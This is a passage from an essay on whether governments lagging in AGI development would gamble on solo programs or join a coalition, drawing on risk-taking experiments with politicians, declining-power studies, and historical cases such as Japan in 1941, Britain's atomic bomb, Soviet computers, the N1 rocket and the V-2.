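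The advantage almost disappears when the chance of success is very small. A 3% chance of getting everything and a 97% chance of nothing would give expected approval of about 30%, only one percentage point above what a very small sure share would bring. Even a modest political penalty for failure would cancel that out. Based on the survey, a leader has little reason to choose a 3% chance of AGI over a 5% coalition share, although the results suggest that the 5% share would be unpopular too.

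The tone of an offer may matter as much as its size. When the Russian leader used moderate language, war was never the more popular choice, however small the American share or high the chance of victory. When he made threats, a president offered a 30% share would gain approval from war if the chance of winning was above 81%. With a 20% share, a 40% chance was enough, and with smaller shares almost any chance was. A coalition that threatened to cut off a lagging country's trade, as in Forethought's plan, could make its own offer harder for that country's leader to accept.

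Members of a coalition would not necessarily each demand 50%. Gottfried and Trager made both countries' claims to the Arctic ambiguous, so an equal split was the obvious fair outcome. They cite research suggesting that people's ideas of fairness also depend on how much each side contributed. Nine founding members might consider a ninth each fair, or shares in proportion to their contributions. Forethought's plan gives the average smaller founder a stake of just under 2%, which is far less than a ninth, but a country that contributed 1% of the project's money and chips might think it generous. Gottfried and Trager also caution that people in weaker countries may respond differently to threats from stronger ones.

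### Does falling behind in AI threaten a leader?

A lost war is hard to hide and often has a clear date and someone to blame, but a country can fall behind in AI for years while its people use foreign systems and live much as before. There doesn't seem to be a clear case of a leader losing office mainly because the country trailed in AI. Unless that changes, most leaders of lagging states are like a leader who expects 0.6 in Goemans and Fey's model, in that they have more to lose than gain from a risky program. A rival's AGI could suddenly change this if it left the country's military helpless or put many of its people out of work, but by then it might be too late for a solo program.

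Timing further weakens the comparison with wartime leaders. A war can turn within months, but a laggard's AGI program might take many years. An elected leader with three years left gains nothing in office from a success that arrives in year eight. The benefits of a coalition share could arrive just as late, so neither option would do much to keep that leader in office. A ruler who expects to stay for decades has more reason both to wait for the prize and to fear being blamed for failure. The wartime comparison would fit better if AGI were only two or three years away, because today's leaders could still be in office when the outcome arrived.

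Slow programs also tempt leaders in a different way, because a leader can announce a national AGI program, open data centers and award contracts well before anyone knows whether it will work. If it fails, a successor will probably have to explain why, much as Ohio's bank superintendents left Home State's bad loans to those who followed them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that announcing the program raises a leader's chance of re-election by three points, while joining a foreign-led project lowers it by two. The leader then prefers the solo program whether its chance of success is 3% or zero, and offering a larger share of the coalition's gains ten years later would not change this. Whether such programs win votes is an open question. If they do, the leader gains most from the parts people can see, and may spend heavily on those even if the program has little chance of reaching AGI.

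Asking to join a coalition could also signal weakness. In one of Myerson's models of a long war, a government proposes compromise only when it is close to collapse, so its enemy treats any proposal as a sign of weakness and refuses to offer good terms. A laggard that asked to join might similarly reveal that its own program was failing, and so receive a smaller share. Its leader would then have a reason to keep a hopeless program running at least until the negotiations were over.

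## How willing are states and their leaders to take risks when losing?

Leaders don't always gamble when they have good reasons to, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. In experiments, serving politicians take more risk when a choice is described as a loss, and some famous decisions for war seem to fit that pattern. But most great powers that lost ground over the past 150 years cut their commitments and avoided fights.

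### Risk-averse about what?

Economists call someone risk-neutral if they are indifferent between taking a gamble and getting its average result for certain. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, points out that this definition works only for goals that come in equal units, such as dollars or lives. Even then, whether someone counts as risk-neutral can depend on which unit the observer picks.

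O'Neill illustrates this with an investor who puts away $10,000 for ten years and values an annual interest rate i at i^1.5. The investor prefers an even chance of 6% or 14% to a sure 10%, which is the gamble's average rate, and so counts as risk-acceptant when outcomes are measured in interest rates. The gamble pays about $17,900 or $37,100, an average of about $27,500. The investor would rather have a sure $27,500 than the gamble, so the same preferences count as risk-averse when outcomes are measured in money.

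Most outcomes in foreign policy have no natural unit. Some scholars place defeat, peace and victory at equal distances along a line and then use a leader's preferences to judge whether the leader is risk-averse. O'Neill objects that splitting "defeat" into a bad defeat and an indecisive one would change the distances, and could change the leader's classification from risk-averse to risk-acceptant. Choosing the uncertain option also doesn't prove a taste for risk, because anyone will choose it if it is attractive enough.

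The break-even probability is still valid despite this criticism, because the numbers used to calculate it can represent how much the state itself values each result. The criticism is a bigger problem for the label "risk-averse", since the same government might look reckless if an observer measures its position in AI by national income and cautious if the measure is military rank.

O'Neill proposes two definitions that need no unit. One compares decision-makers. If one government would need a 10% chance of solo success to turn down a coalition share, and another facing a matching choice would need only 3%, the first is more risk-averse. This definition supports statements like "Britain was more willing to take risks than America", but it can't show that either was risk-acceptant in an absolute sense.

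The other definition applies to goals made up of several separate goods. Suppose someone can have an even chance of getting both a car and a boat or neither, or can be sure of getting exactly one of them, with a coin toss deciding which. Either way there is a 50% chance of the car and a 50% chance of the boat. A person who prefers to be sure of one is risk-averse, which means that

u(car) + u(boat) > u(nothing) + u(both)

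where u is how much the person values each result. O'Neill combines this with a model by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which two good things received together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, and two bad things together are less bad than their sum. People should then be cautious about gains and take risks over losses, as in prospect theory, but without any need to measure security in units.

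The definition doesn't work for goods that are useless apart, such as left and right shoes, to use O'Neill's example. For a laggard, the two goods might be wealth and military security, since wealth that a country cannot defend may be of little use to it. A government could then gamble on getting both or neither because one alone would be worth little, whatever its attitude to risk.

### Experiments on serving politicians

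Experiments avoid much of this trouble because the researcher sets the prizes and the odds. The most common task is the "Asian disease" problem, in which an outbreak will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, so both save 200 people on average. Some participants read how many people each program would save, while others read how many would die under the same programs, with 400 deaths under the certain one.

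In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave this problem to 154 legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of those countries. The percentages below, from the paper's supporting materials, are the estimated shares who chose the risky program.

| | Legislators, lives saved | Legislators, deaths | Citizens, lives saved | Citizens, deaths |
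|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 80% | 36% | 71% |
| Belgium | 41% | 83% | 32% | 74% |
| Canada | 34% | 79% | 37% | 72% |
| Israel | 53% | 69% | 39% | 66% |

Describing the results as deaths raised risk-taking by 39 points among legislators and 35 among citizens, a difference too small to show that the two groups respond differently. The effect is unclear among the Israeli legislators, but the sample included only 29 of them.

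In a second task, 382 legislators and over 4,400 citizens considered a government loan program that had cost $500 million and had yet to recover either $50 million or $200 million of it. Officials wanted another $100 million to continue for one more year, and projected that the program would then recover both the new money and the whole shortfall. About 84% of legislators voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more prone than citizens to escalate a commitment because of money already spent.

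That conclusion may be too strong. Anyone who believed the officials' projection had good reason to vote yes, so legislators may have trusted it more. Support also didn't rise with the size of the past loss. It was 81% after the $200 million shortfall and 86% after the $50 million one, even though the projected return on the new money was better after the larger shortfall. Still, most legislators in the experiment agreed to pay, and their task resembles that of a government whose officials are asking for one more year of funding for a failing AI program.

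Other studies found that politicians' attitudes to risk were somewhat steadier than students'. *How politicians make decisions under risk* found that politicians departed from standard theory but were less cautious about gains and less drawn to risk over losses than students were. Linde and Vis also compared Dutch members of parliament with students. According to Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, which summarizes that experiment, the members of parliament switched between caution and risk as students did but were less inclined to overweight very small probabilities. In prospect theory, such overweighting makes a long shot at AGI attractive.

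Linde and Vis also tried to find out what politicians count as losing. Votes seemed to matter more than policy in setting their reference point. A leader whose country is falling behind in AI may therefore not feel they are losing while their polls are good.

Electoral pressure might make politicians more willing to gamble. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a version of the disease problem to 440 American local politicians. Reminding them that the public would judge their decision increased risk-taking, but only among those who wanted to run again. The earlier study of three countries found no such effect. There, 54% of legislators chose the risky program under high accountability and 60% under low accountability, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

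Politicians may also be somewhat more comfortable with risk in general. In *Reluctant to Reform?*, Thomas, Heß and Wagner (2017) surveyed 175 members of the German parliament and 106 ministry officials, and concluded that risk aversion could not explain why governments put off reforms. They call both groups "risk-loving" in the paper's subtitle.

In the broadest comparison, Joshua Kertzer collected many kinds of political experiment that had been run on both elites and ordinary people. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12%. Chance alone would produce about eight. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, caution that many of the original experiments may have had no effect on anyone, in which case finding the same result in both groups means little. But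 they also confirmed Kertzer's other main result, a strong correlation between the decisions and attitudes of elites and the public.

So politicians probably respond to losses much as citizens do, but it is less clear what this implies for a choice like the one in AI. In the disease problem, the risky program is as good on average as the safe one, whereas a gamble for resurrection is usually worse. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a person who thinks in terms of deaths would keep choosing the risky program until its chance of success fell from a third to about a sixth, where it would save 100 people on average instead of 200. That would be a large sacrifice to avoid a certain loss, but these studies of politicians used the version with equal averages, so they did not test whether politicians would make it. They also tested legislators and local councillors one at a time, with imaginary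 stakes, whereas a decision about AGI would involve a head of government and many advisers.

### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Case studies examine such decisions more directly. Rose McDermott, for example, compared the decisions of Britain, France and the United States in the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France sent troops as their influence in the region was collapsing, while the United States stayed out. Barbara Farnham argued that President Franklin Roosevelt became more willing to act during the Munich crisis of 1938 when his sense of what was at stake changed. Japan's decision to attack the United States is probably the closest case to a long shot, because its leaders recorded both their doubts about winning and their fear of waiting.

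In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil in response. Japan had been buying about 80% of its oil from America. At the end of the month Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that oil reserves would last two years, or a year and a half in wartime. The emperor asked whether Japan could win as decisively as it had beaten the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905. Nagano replied that he was not sure Japan could win at all.

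Waiting looked worse to Japan's leaders every month. Japan's fleet was about 70% as large as the American one in late 1941, but American shipbuilding would reduce that to about half by 1943 and less than a third by 1944. In early September Nagano compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation but might be saved by a dangerous one. General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, told a conference on 5 November that Japan would be a third-class nation within two or three years if it just sat tight.

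Japan's top leaders do not seem to have put a number on their chance of victory. The navy was fairly confident about the first two years but said it could not predict the rest. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned a year earlier that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. In August, young officials at the government's Total War Research Institute simulated the war and concluded that Japan would lose. Tojo answered that wars do not go according to plan. Officially, Japan hoped that Germany would defeat Britain and that the Americans would then lose the will to continue, but it had little control over either.

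In a 2018 book on the economists who advised the Japanese army, the economic historian Kuniaki Makino uses prospect theory to explain Japan's decision to go to war. Peace meant almost certain decline, while war meant a very high chance of disaster and a small chance of a tolerable settlement. On this account, pessimistic forecasts did not deter the leaders because the same forecasts also made peace under the embargo look like a certain loss.

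But Japan could instead have negotiated an end to the embargo by withdrawing troops from China. Such a deal need not have looked like a loss compared with Japan's position in 1936, before its full-scale invasion of China. It looked like one in 1941 because the army had lost soldiers in four years of conquest and regarded the territory it had taken as already Japan's. A state that has announced its own AGI program and built a national story around it could similarly come to see accepting a share in a coalition as a loss, even though it never quite had what it would be giving up.

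### What else could explain it?

Jack Levy, a political scientist who did much to bring prospect theory into the study of war, discusses its conceptual and methodological problems as well as its uses in *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (2003). According to O'Neill, Levy's main concern is that the experiments behind the theory gave people simpler and more clearly structured choices than national leaders face. Historians also risk inferring a leader's reference point from the gamble they are trying to explain. For Jonathan Mercer, who reviewed the field in 2005, the main difficulty is determining whether leaders see themselves as gaining or losing. Prospect theory doesn't supply the answer, so researchers have to infer it from the status quo or from leaders' aspirations, analogies or emotions.

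One reply is to fix the reference point using evidence from before the decision. Jeffrey Taliaferro, who also studied Japan in 1941, uses the position that leaders expected their country to hold. The Japanese records make this fairly convincing, since leaders spoke of decline throughout the conferences in the months before the attack. Experiments can also help by showing which dimension usually matters, as Linde and Vis tried to do with votes and policy.

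Ordinary calculation can explain the same choice, though. Suppose Japan's leaders valued keeping their empire at 100, slow decline under the embargo at 20 and defeat at 0. War was then worth choosing if they saw at least a 20% chance of success, even if they treated losses no differently from gains. If a settlement with the United States was available and they should have valued it at 40, they needed a 40% chance. A historian who thinks they privately put the odds at 30% could call the decision reasonable or reckless, depending on whether the settlement counts as a real alternative. The surviving records don't establish either the odds they saw or the value of a settlement.

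Levy also objects that prospect theory describes individuals, while governments decide in groups. In Tokyo the army, the navy and the civilian ministers all had a say. In October 1941 the navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, had serious doubts about fighting America but left the choice to the prime minister instead of saying openly that the navy could not win. Admitting that would have embarrassed a service that had spent years asking for money to fight this war. The decision to go to war may have come from rivalry between the services, without any one person weighing a certain loss against a gamble.

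In *Prospect theory and political decision-making*, Vis (2011) discusses whether individual attitudes carry over to collective decisions, a question that is still open. *Prospect Theory and Political Decision-Making* (2019) suggests that researchers should work out the conditions under which the theory applies to decisions made by institutions. In 1997, Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte used Japan's 1941 decision to test whether groups also judge risks from a reference point. A group whose members all see the same loss might well behave like an individual, but if they disagree about what is being lost, the outcome may depend on who controls the agenda.

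Japan's choice also differs from the failing bank's, because many of Japan's leaders expected to suffer from a defeat themselves. Their decision looks more like misjudgment, or a desperate attempt to protect what they valued, than a gamble whose losses would fall mostly on others.

### Most declining powers cut back

The best counter-evidence comes from a study that selected states because they were in decline, regardless of how they responded. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking of great powers by economic output and stayed there for at least five years. They then examined whether each one retrenched, meaning it reduced its foreign commitments to fit its means.

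The Belfer Center summary *Resurrecting Retrenchment* reports that declining great powers retrenched in 11 to 15 of 18 cases, or 61% to 83%. In one to four of the cases, war broke out close to the time the power fell in rank. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Over five years they cut military personnel by 0.8%, while other great powers added 2.1%. They raised military spending by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the others.

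Faster decline led to deeper cuts, which counts against the view that desperation produces gambles. Democracies and non-democracies in decline were about equally likely to retrench. Great powers in steep decline also turned to other countries for help, signing an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, about twice the usual number. These agreements are perhaps the closest parallel in the data to accepting a share in a joint AGI project, although an ally usually keeps its own army, while a member of a joint project might have to give up its own program.

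MacDonald and Parent also think retrenchment works. Six of the 15 states that retrenched recovered their former rank, and none of the others did. But that count includes only three states that did not retrench. If each of them had the same 40% chance of recovering, there would be about a 22% chance that none did, so the comparison is weak evidence of which policy is better.

MacDonald and Parent's later book reduced the list to 16 cases and added detailed histories of Britain, France and Russia. Only two of the 16 declining powers stuck to the status quo, according to The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019). In *Decline or Renewal?*, the historian Philip Zelikow (2019) broadly agrees with the book's argument but objects to how it finds its cases. He complains that a ranking based only on economic output shows no decline for the United States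 or China since 1950. Kyle Haynes had raised a related objection to the original article in *Correspondence* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012). MacDonald and Parent answer that output is objective and that the alternatives can't be applied consistently across countries and periods.

The missing Chinese cases show why this matters. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, when tens of millions were starving, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, it sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow reads the first response as aggressive and the second as retrenchment. The output measure also misses Germany before 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing strength even though their own economy was doing well.

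Gambling depends on what leaders believe, so a test should select states whose leaders thought they were losing. Zelikow would search each great power's history for serious debates about decline, including any in which it considered preventive war, as the United States did between 1949 and 1954. He expects that a list three times as long would still support MacDonald and Parent. That seems plausible, because most debates about decline don't end in war, but nobody appears to have made the count.

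Recovering states can also take dangerous risks. After losing to Japan in 1905, Russia pulled back from its ambitions in East Asia, repaired relations with Britain and rebuilt its economy. By 1914 its leaders felt strong enough to stop backing down in the Balkans. On this view, a laggard that has just begun to catch up might be more likely to take risks than one falling further behind.

Later work has paid more attention to a declining state's options. *Grand Strategies of Declining Powers* (MacDonald and Parent 2021) lists expansion, bluffing, binding, retrenchment and appeasement. Binding, in which states tie themselves and others to shared arrangements, is the option most like a joint project. Joshua Shifrinson argues that rising states prey less on a declining state that can still do them serious harm. If so, a laggard has a reason to keep some capability of its own even when it has no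 hope of winning, and a coalition that required complete dependence might deter it from joining.

None of this translates directly to AI, because a great power in decline has distant bases and promises to allies that it can give up, while a laggard in AI may have nothing similar to cut. Retrenchment in AI would mean using other countries' models, or concentrating on applications instead of frontier systems. A state can also retrench and gamble at once, by reducing foreign commitments and spending the money on a risky weapon or technology. That state would look cautious in MacDonald and Parent's figures on troops, budgets and disputes.

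### Gambles are easier to remember

Pearl Harbor is better known than the times a great power quietly closed some bases and signed a treaty. The cases that historians write about are therefore a biased sample of the choices that losing states faced.

Suppose 100 states are losing ground, and 10 of them gamble while 90 adjust. Eight of the gambles fail. If historians write about all eight failures, one of the two successes and three of the adjustments, then nine of the 12 cases in the literature are gambles. A reader would conclude that three-quarters of losing states gamble, when only one in ten does.

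O'Neill noticed a version of this in studies that use prospect theory. The actions they call risky are mostly ones that leaders later regretted, while people tend to remember successful gambles as good judgment. Scholars are more likely to choose Kennedy's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs as an example of risk-taking than his naval blockade during the missile crisis, although the blockade risked far more.

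MacDonald and Parent start from a list of states in decline, which largely removes this bias for wars, because wars are hard to hide. This helps less with technology, because a secret weapons program that failed may have left only a budget line under another name, and historians may never have counted it as a gamble.

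## What did states do when they fell behind in earlier technology races?

A state that falls behind in a technology can join the leader's project, copy the leader's designs, or stake its money on its own project. Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany tried all of these between 1940 and 1974. Britain's pursuit of the atomic bomb most closely matches the choice between a solo program and a coalition share, because Britain had both options.

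### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain started in the lead. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A government committee code-named MAUD reported in July 1941 that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, told him that the scientists gave odds of ten to one in favour of success within two years. Cherwell's own guess was between one chance in three and one in two. Churchill gave his approval on 30 August, writing that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement (Attlee and Churchill, *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill on the Atomic Bomb*, 1945).

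In October President Franklin Roosevelt suggested that the United States and Britain coordinate their work or run it jointly. Churchill took two months to reply and committed himself to very little. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, thinks the British were unenthusiastic because they felt ahead in the science and failed to see how much American industry would matter. Cherwell had also warned Churchill that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. He said that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

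Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, counts this response among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with the United States. But it may have done less harm than that suggests. *Churchill's Bomb*, a Physics Today review of Graham Farmelo's book on the subject, questions whether Roosevelt was really proposing an equal partnership and whether one would have lasted into the Cold War.

Within a year the United States had overtaken Britain. The attack on Pearl Harbor released huge sums for the American project, while Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. In June 1942 Churchill asked Roosevelt to pool all their information on equal terms. On 30 July Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have almost nothing to bring to a merger. But American officials no longer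 saw much need for British help. In February 1943 Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, complained that the American War Department wanted information about British experiments but would share none about its own.

British officials then worked out what going alone would take. A plant to separate uranium would cost up to £50 million to build, and a reactor to make plutonium, the other possible bomb material, could take five years. The whole effort would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe. The officials unanimously advised approaching the Americans again first. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Churchill took studies of an independent bomb to Washington that May to put pressure on Roosevelt. The threat was weak. Fakley, in *The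 British Mission*, reports that the Americans already expected their project to cost more than $1 billion, while Britain spent about half a million pounds, or $2 million, on its own in 1943.

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 made Britain a junior partner in the American bomb project. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. In return, Britain agreed to let the American president set the terms on which it could profit from atomic energy after the war, under the fourth clause, printed in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British team, gave up on building a bomb in Britain during the war and sent his scientists to America. Nineteen went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and six of them led research groups there.

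Britain had fallen behind by then, and it accepted the share. It had almost no chance of building its own bomb in time to matter, so even poor terms were better than going alone. It also had little to fear from coming second, because an American bomb would help defeat Germany too. A state that sees the leader in AI as an enemy would have much more to fear from coming second.

Britain's share in the American bomb project ended soon after the war. In 1944 Roosevelt had promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue until both countries agreed to end it, but he never told anyone in his own government. Congress also did not know about the Quebec Agreement when it passed the McMahon Act in August 1946, which banned sharing atomic secrets with other countries. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb at a meeting that excluded the main economic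 ministers. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. A few months earlier, after an unpleasant telephone call with his American counterpart, he had said, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

This solo program was not much of a long shot, because everyone knew by 1947 that the bomb worked and British scientists had helped to make one. Fakley credits the wartime collaboration with changing the course of the British program, and reports that when the two countries began sharing designs again in 1958, their technology had developed in remarkably similar ways. Cherwell had been right to fear dependence, since Congress could cancel the promises, but Britain still benefited from its share in the wartime project because its scientists kept what they had learned. A wary state might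 reasonably prefer a place for its engineers in a joint AGI project to a larger claim on the project's future income. The leader would prefer the opposite, since those engineers could one day go home and build a rival.

### The Soviet Union copies IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Most Soviet computers were then incompatible with one another, and there was little software for any of them. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified records to show that by 1967 Soviet leaders knew their earlier efforts to speed up computer production had failed and the gap was still growing.

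That year the government faced what the historian Anne Fitzpatrick, whom Cappiello follows, calls a "Make-or-Take" decision. It could back a domestic design, such as the engineer Bashir Rameev's Ural series, which was already fairly close to a family of compatible computers. It could work with French companies, or buy a license from ICL in Britain or Siemens in West Germany, whose computers resembled IBM's. Or it could copy IBM's System/360 without IBM's help, since an American embargo kept the company out of the Soviet market.

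V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, defends the decision to copy in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He argues that a new domestic design would have been largely theoretical, and that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write the operating systems and other basic software it would need. An accurate copy could use IBM's software. Talks with the French produced no agreement, and the government did not provide the foreign currency for a British or German license in time, while translated IBM manuals were already on sale in Soviet bookshops.

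Copying was also risky, because many engineers doubted that a Soviet machine could match the original closely enough to run its software. Levin doesn't estimate the odds, but the range of likely results was narrow. The project could hardly beat IBM, and because the design already worked, it was unlikely to leave the country with nothing.

Levin dates the final choice to the end of 1969. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the real decision about ten years before the article, when System/360 was new. If Holland is right, the later debate over alternatives may have mattered less than Levin's account implies.

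The first three models were meant to run at 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations per second, according to Levin in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*. The Soviet Union and its allies eventually built more than 15,000 computers in the series, and users gained a large stock of working programs.

Copying could not close the gap with IBM. Production of the copies began in the early 1970s, after IBM had already announced its next family, System/370. If a country takes seven years to copy a machine and the leader keeps moving at the same pace, the country stays seven years behind. The Soviet Union also gave less support to designs that might have done better. The BESM-6, a domestic computer that entered production in 1968, ran at about a million operations per second. That was roughly twice the target for the fastest of the first three copies, though the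 comparison is imprecise because one computer may do more in each operation than another. Factories made only 355 BESM-6s in 19 years.

Bodrova and Kalinov blame the decision partly on rivalry between ministries, and say the authorities ignored alternatives that leading scientists proposed. Levin has an obvious interest in defending a project he led. But a domestic series might have struggled too, because the government sharply cut funding for its 1967 computer plan and never had enough specialists to carry it out.

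The Soviet government also had no strong reason to gamble. Levin recalls that few customers, if any, could name a problem they urgently needed a computer to solve, and Bodrova and Kalinov think the leadership failed to see how important the industry was. A government that expected computers to decide the Cold War might have taken more risk to catch up.

### The N1 moon rocket

The Soviet government took much greater risks to reach the Moon. President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a landing in May 1961, and in September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go together. The Soviet Union, which had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, did not accept, though Nikita Khrushchev's son later said that his father had been coming round to the idea. The Soviet leadership did not approve its own landing until August 1964. By then Kennedy was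 dead, and Congress had barred spending on a joint landing with any communist country without congressional consent.

The Soviet lunar rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage. If each engine works 99% of the time, at least one will fail on about a quarter of flights. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, therefore planned a control system that would shut down a faulty engine and the one opposite it to keep the rocket balanced as it flew on. But the engines used valves that opened with a small explosive charge and could not close again, so an engine could not fly after a test firing. Engineers tested a few from each batch and flew the others.

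Soviet engineers never test-fired the first stage of their N1 moon rocket as a whole. To save time and money, Korolev had decided not to build a stand large enough to hold it, over the objections of Leonid Voskresensky, his deputy for testing. The United States built such stands for its Saturn V and fired the first stages on the ground before flying them.

All four N1 launches failed. On the first, in February 1969, the control system mistakenly shut down two engines within seconds of liftoff. Vibration then helped start a fire, and the system cut off the remaining engines about a minute into the flight. On 3 July the second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The third rocket spun out of control in 1971, and the fourth broke up in November 1972, shortly before its first stage was due to shut down. Ground tests would probably have exposed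 some of these faults, though perhaps not the unexpected exhaust flows that made the third rocket spin.

Skipping tests can make sense for a state that cares only about being first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fully tested rocket had an 80% chance of landing successfully but could not be ready before 1972, while a rushed one had a 5% chance of landing successfully by mid-1969. If second place is worth nothing, the rushed rocket is the better choice.

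Thrift and habit may have mattered as much as desperation. Korolev rejected the test stand years before the Americans were close to landing, and Soviet engineers were used to finding faults by launching missiles and fixing whatever broke. The race to be first also can't explain the launches of 1971 and 1972, which look more like the votes in the loan experiment, where legislators funded a failing program for another year. By the time the leadership stopped the N1 in 1974, it had already found another contest to win, having launched the first space station in April 1971.

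### Germany's V-2

Germany led the world in rocketry, but by 1943 it was losing the war. It built about 25,000 aircraft that year, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together built nearly 150,000. The V-2, a ballistic missile that no defense could intercept, seemed to offer a way to strike London without bombers.

The German army had been working on large rockets since the 1930s, but the program became a desperate gamble only as the war turned against Germany. After the V-2 missile's first successful flight in October 1942, Adolf Hitler approved mass production that December, and he gave it top priority in July 1943, after the defeats at Stalingrad and in Tunisia. Germany could have put the resources into fighters, anti-aircraft missiles, or more V-1 flying bombs, which carried a similar warhead for a small fraction of the price. It could not choose a moderate settlement,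 because the Allies had announced in January 1943 that they would accept only unconditional surrender.

No one seems to have recorded a careful estimate of the V-2's chance of changing the course of the war. Walter Dornberger, the general in charge of the rocket program, later said that Hitler had demanded an annihilating effect and that he had told Hitler his team never had one in mind.

Germany fired about 3,000 V-2 missiles from September 1944, each with a warhead of about one ton. Together they delivered about 3,000 tons, while Allied bombers dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany during the war. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that V-2 attacks killed about 5,000 people, and that about twice as many prisoners died doing forced labor to produce the missiles.

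Neufeld puts the cost at about 2 billion marks, or $500 million at the time, which is more than 600,000 marks for each missile fired. This was about a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb, but Germany's economy was so much smaller that Neufeld considers the burden roughly equal. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated after the war that the resources Germany put into the V-1 and V-2 could have produced 24,000 fighters. That figure probably overstates the military loss, because by late 1944 Germany lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use the fighters it already had.

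The V-2 resembles the failing bank's bet in some ways. Germany's leaders could not expect to survive defeat, and prisoners and ordinary Germans bore much of the burden. But even if every missile had worked perfectly, a few thousand tons of explosives would not have forced Britain out of the war or saved Germany's leaders. They seem to have misjudged what success would bring, which is a different error from accepting poor odds of a valuable prize.

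### What might explain the different choices

Britain needs three rows in a comparison because its position changed so much.

| Case | Credible share on offer? | Could it imitate the leader? | Was defeat near? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1941 | Perhaps | No need, as it was ahead | A real danger | Keep its own project |
| Britain, 1943 | Yes, for the war | Not in time | No | Junior share |
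| Britain, 1947 | No | Yes, from experience | No | Its own bomb |
| Soviet computing | No | Yes | No | Copy IBM |
| N1 | Briefly, in 1963 | Not in time | Only a loss of prestige | Rushed solo program |
| V-2 | No | Not in time to change the war | Yes | Unproven weapon |

Britain in 1941 and the Soviet Union in 1963 both let an offer of partnership pass while they had reason to think they were ahead. Britain became eager for a merger once it fell behind, but by then the Americans had lost interest. A leading AI state could likewise have little interest in a partnership by the time a lagging state wants one, unless it has some reason beyond technical help to include that state. Roosevelt had such a reason in 1943, because he needed British cooperation on the invasion of France. None of these offers was a standing arrangement like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises civilian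 technology to states that give up the bomb.

**Imitation.** A state that can copy has a safe option even when nobody offers it a share. This may discourage a gamble, as it seems to have done in Soviet computing, and China's AI companies can likewise learn from foreign models. But copying can also make a gamble less risky if it remains possible after a failed program. Suppose copying is worth 0.06 of the prize and a solo attempt uses extra resources worth 0.01. If the state could still copy just as well after failing, it would need only about a 1.1% chance of success to go alone. If the failed attempt used up so many years and engineers that copying was then worth only 0.03, it would need about 4.1%.

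**Defeat.** Germany put scarce resources into an unproven weapon when it was close to losing everything, which fits the usual story that states gamble when they are close to defeat. Britain also backed an unproven weapon when its survival was in doubt, but in 1941 it was risking very little money, and Cherwell thought the odds of success could be as good as even. The Soviet Union rushed the N1 when it faced nothing worse than embarrassment. Being close to defeat may encourage states to take long shots, but these cases do not show that it is necessary.

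Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible combinations, several of which have no case, and the countries differed in wealth, political system and relations with the leader. The cases were chosen because they are well documented and suit the question, so they can't show how often lagging states gamble. None of these races gave its winner permanent control over everyone else; the American atomic monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949.

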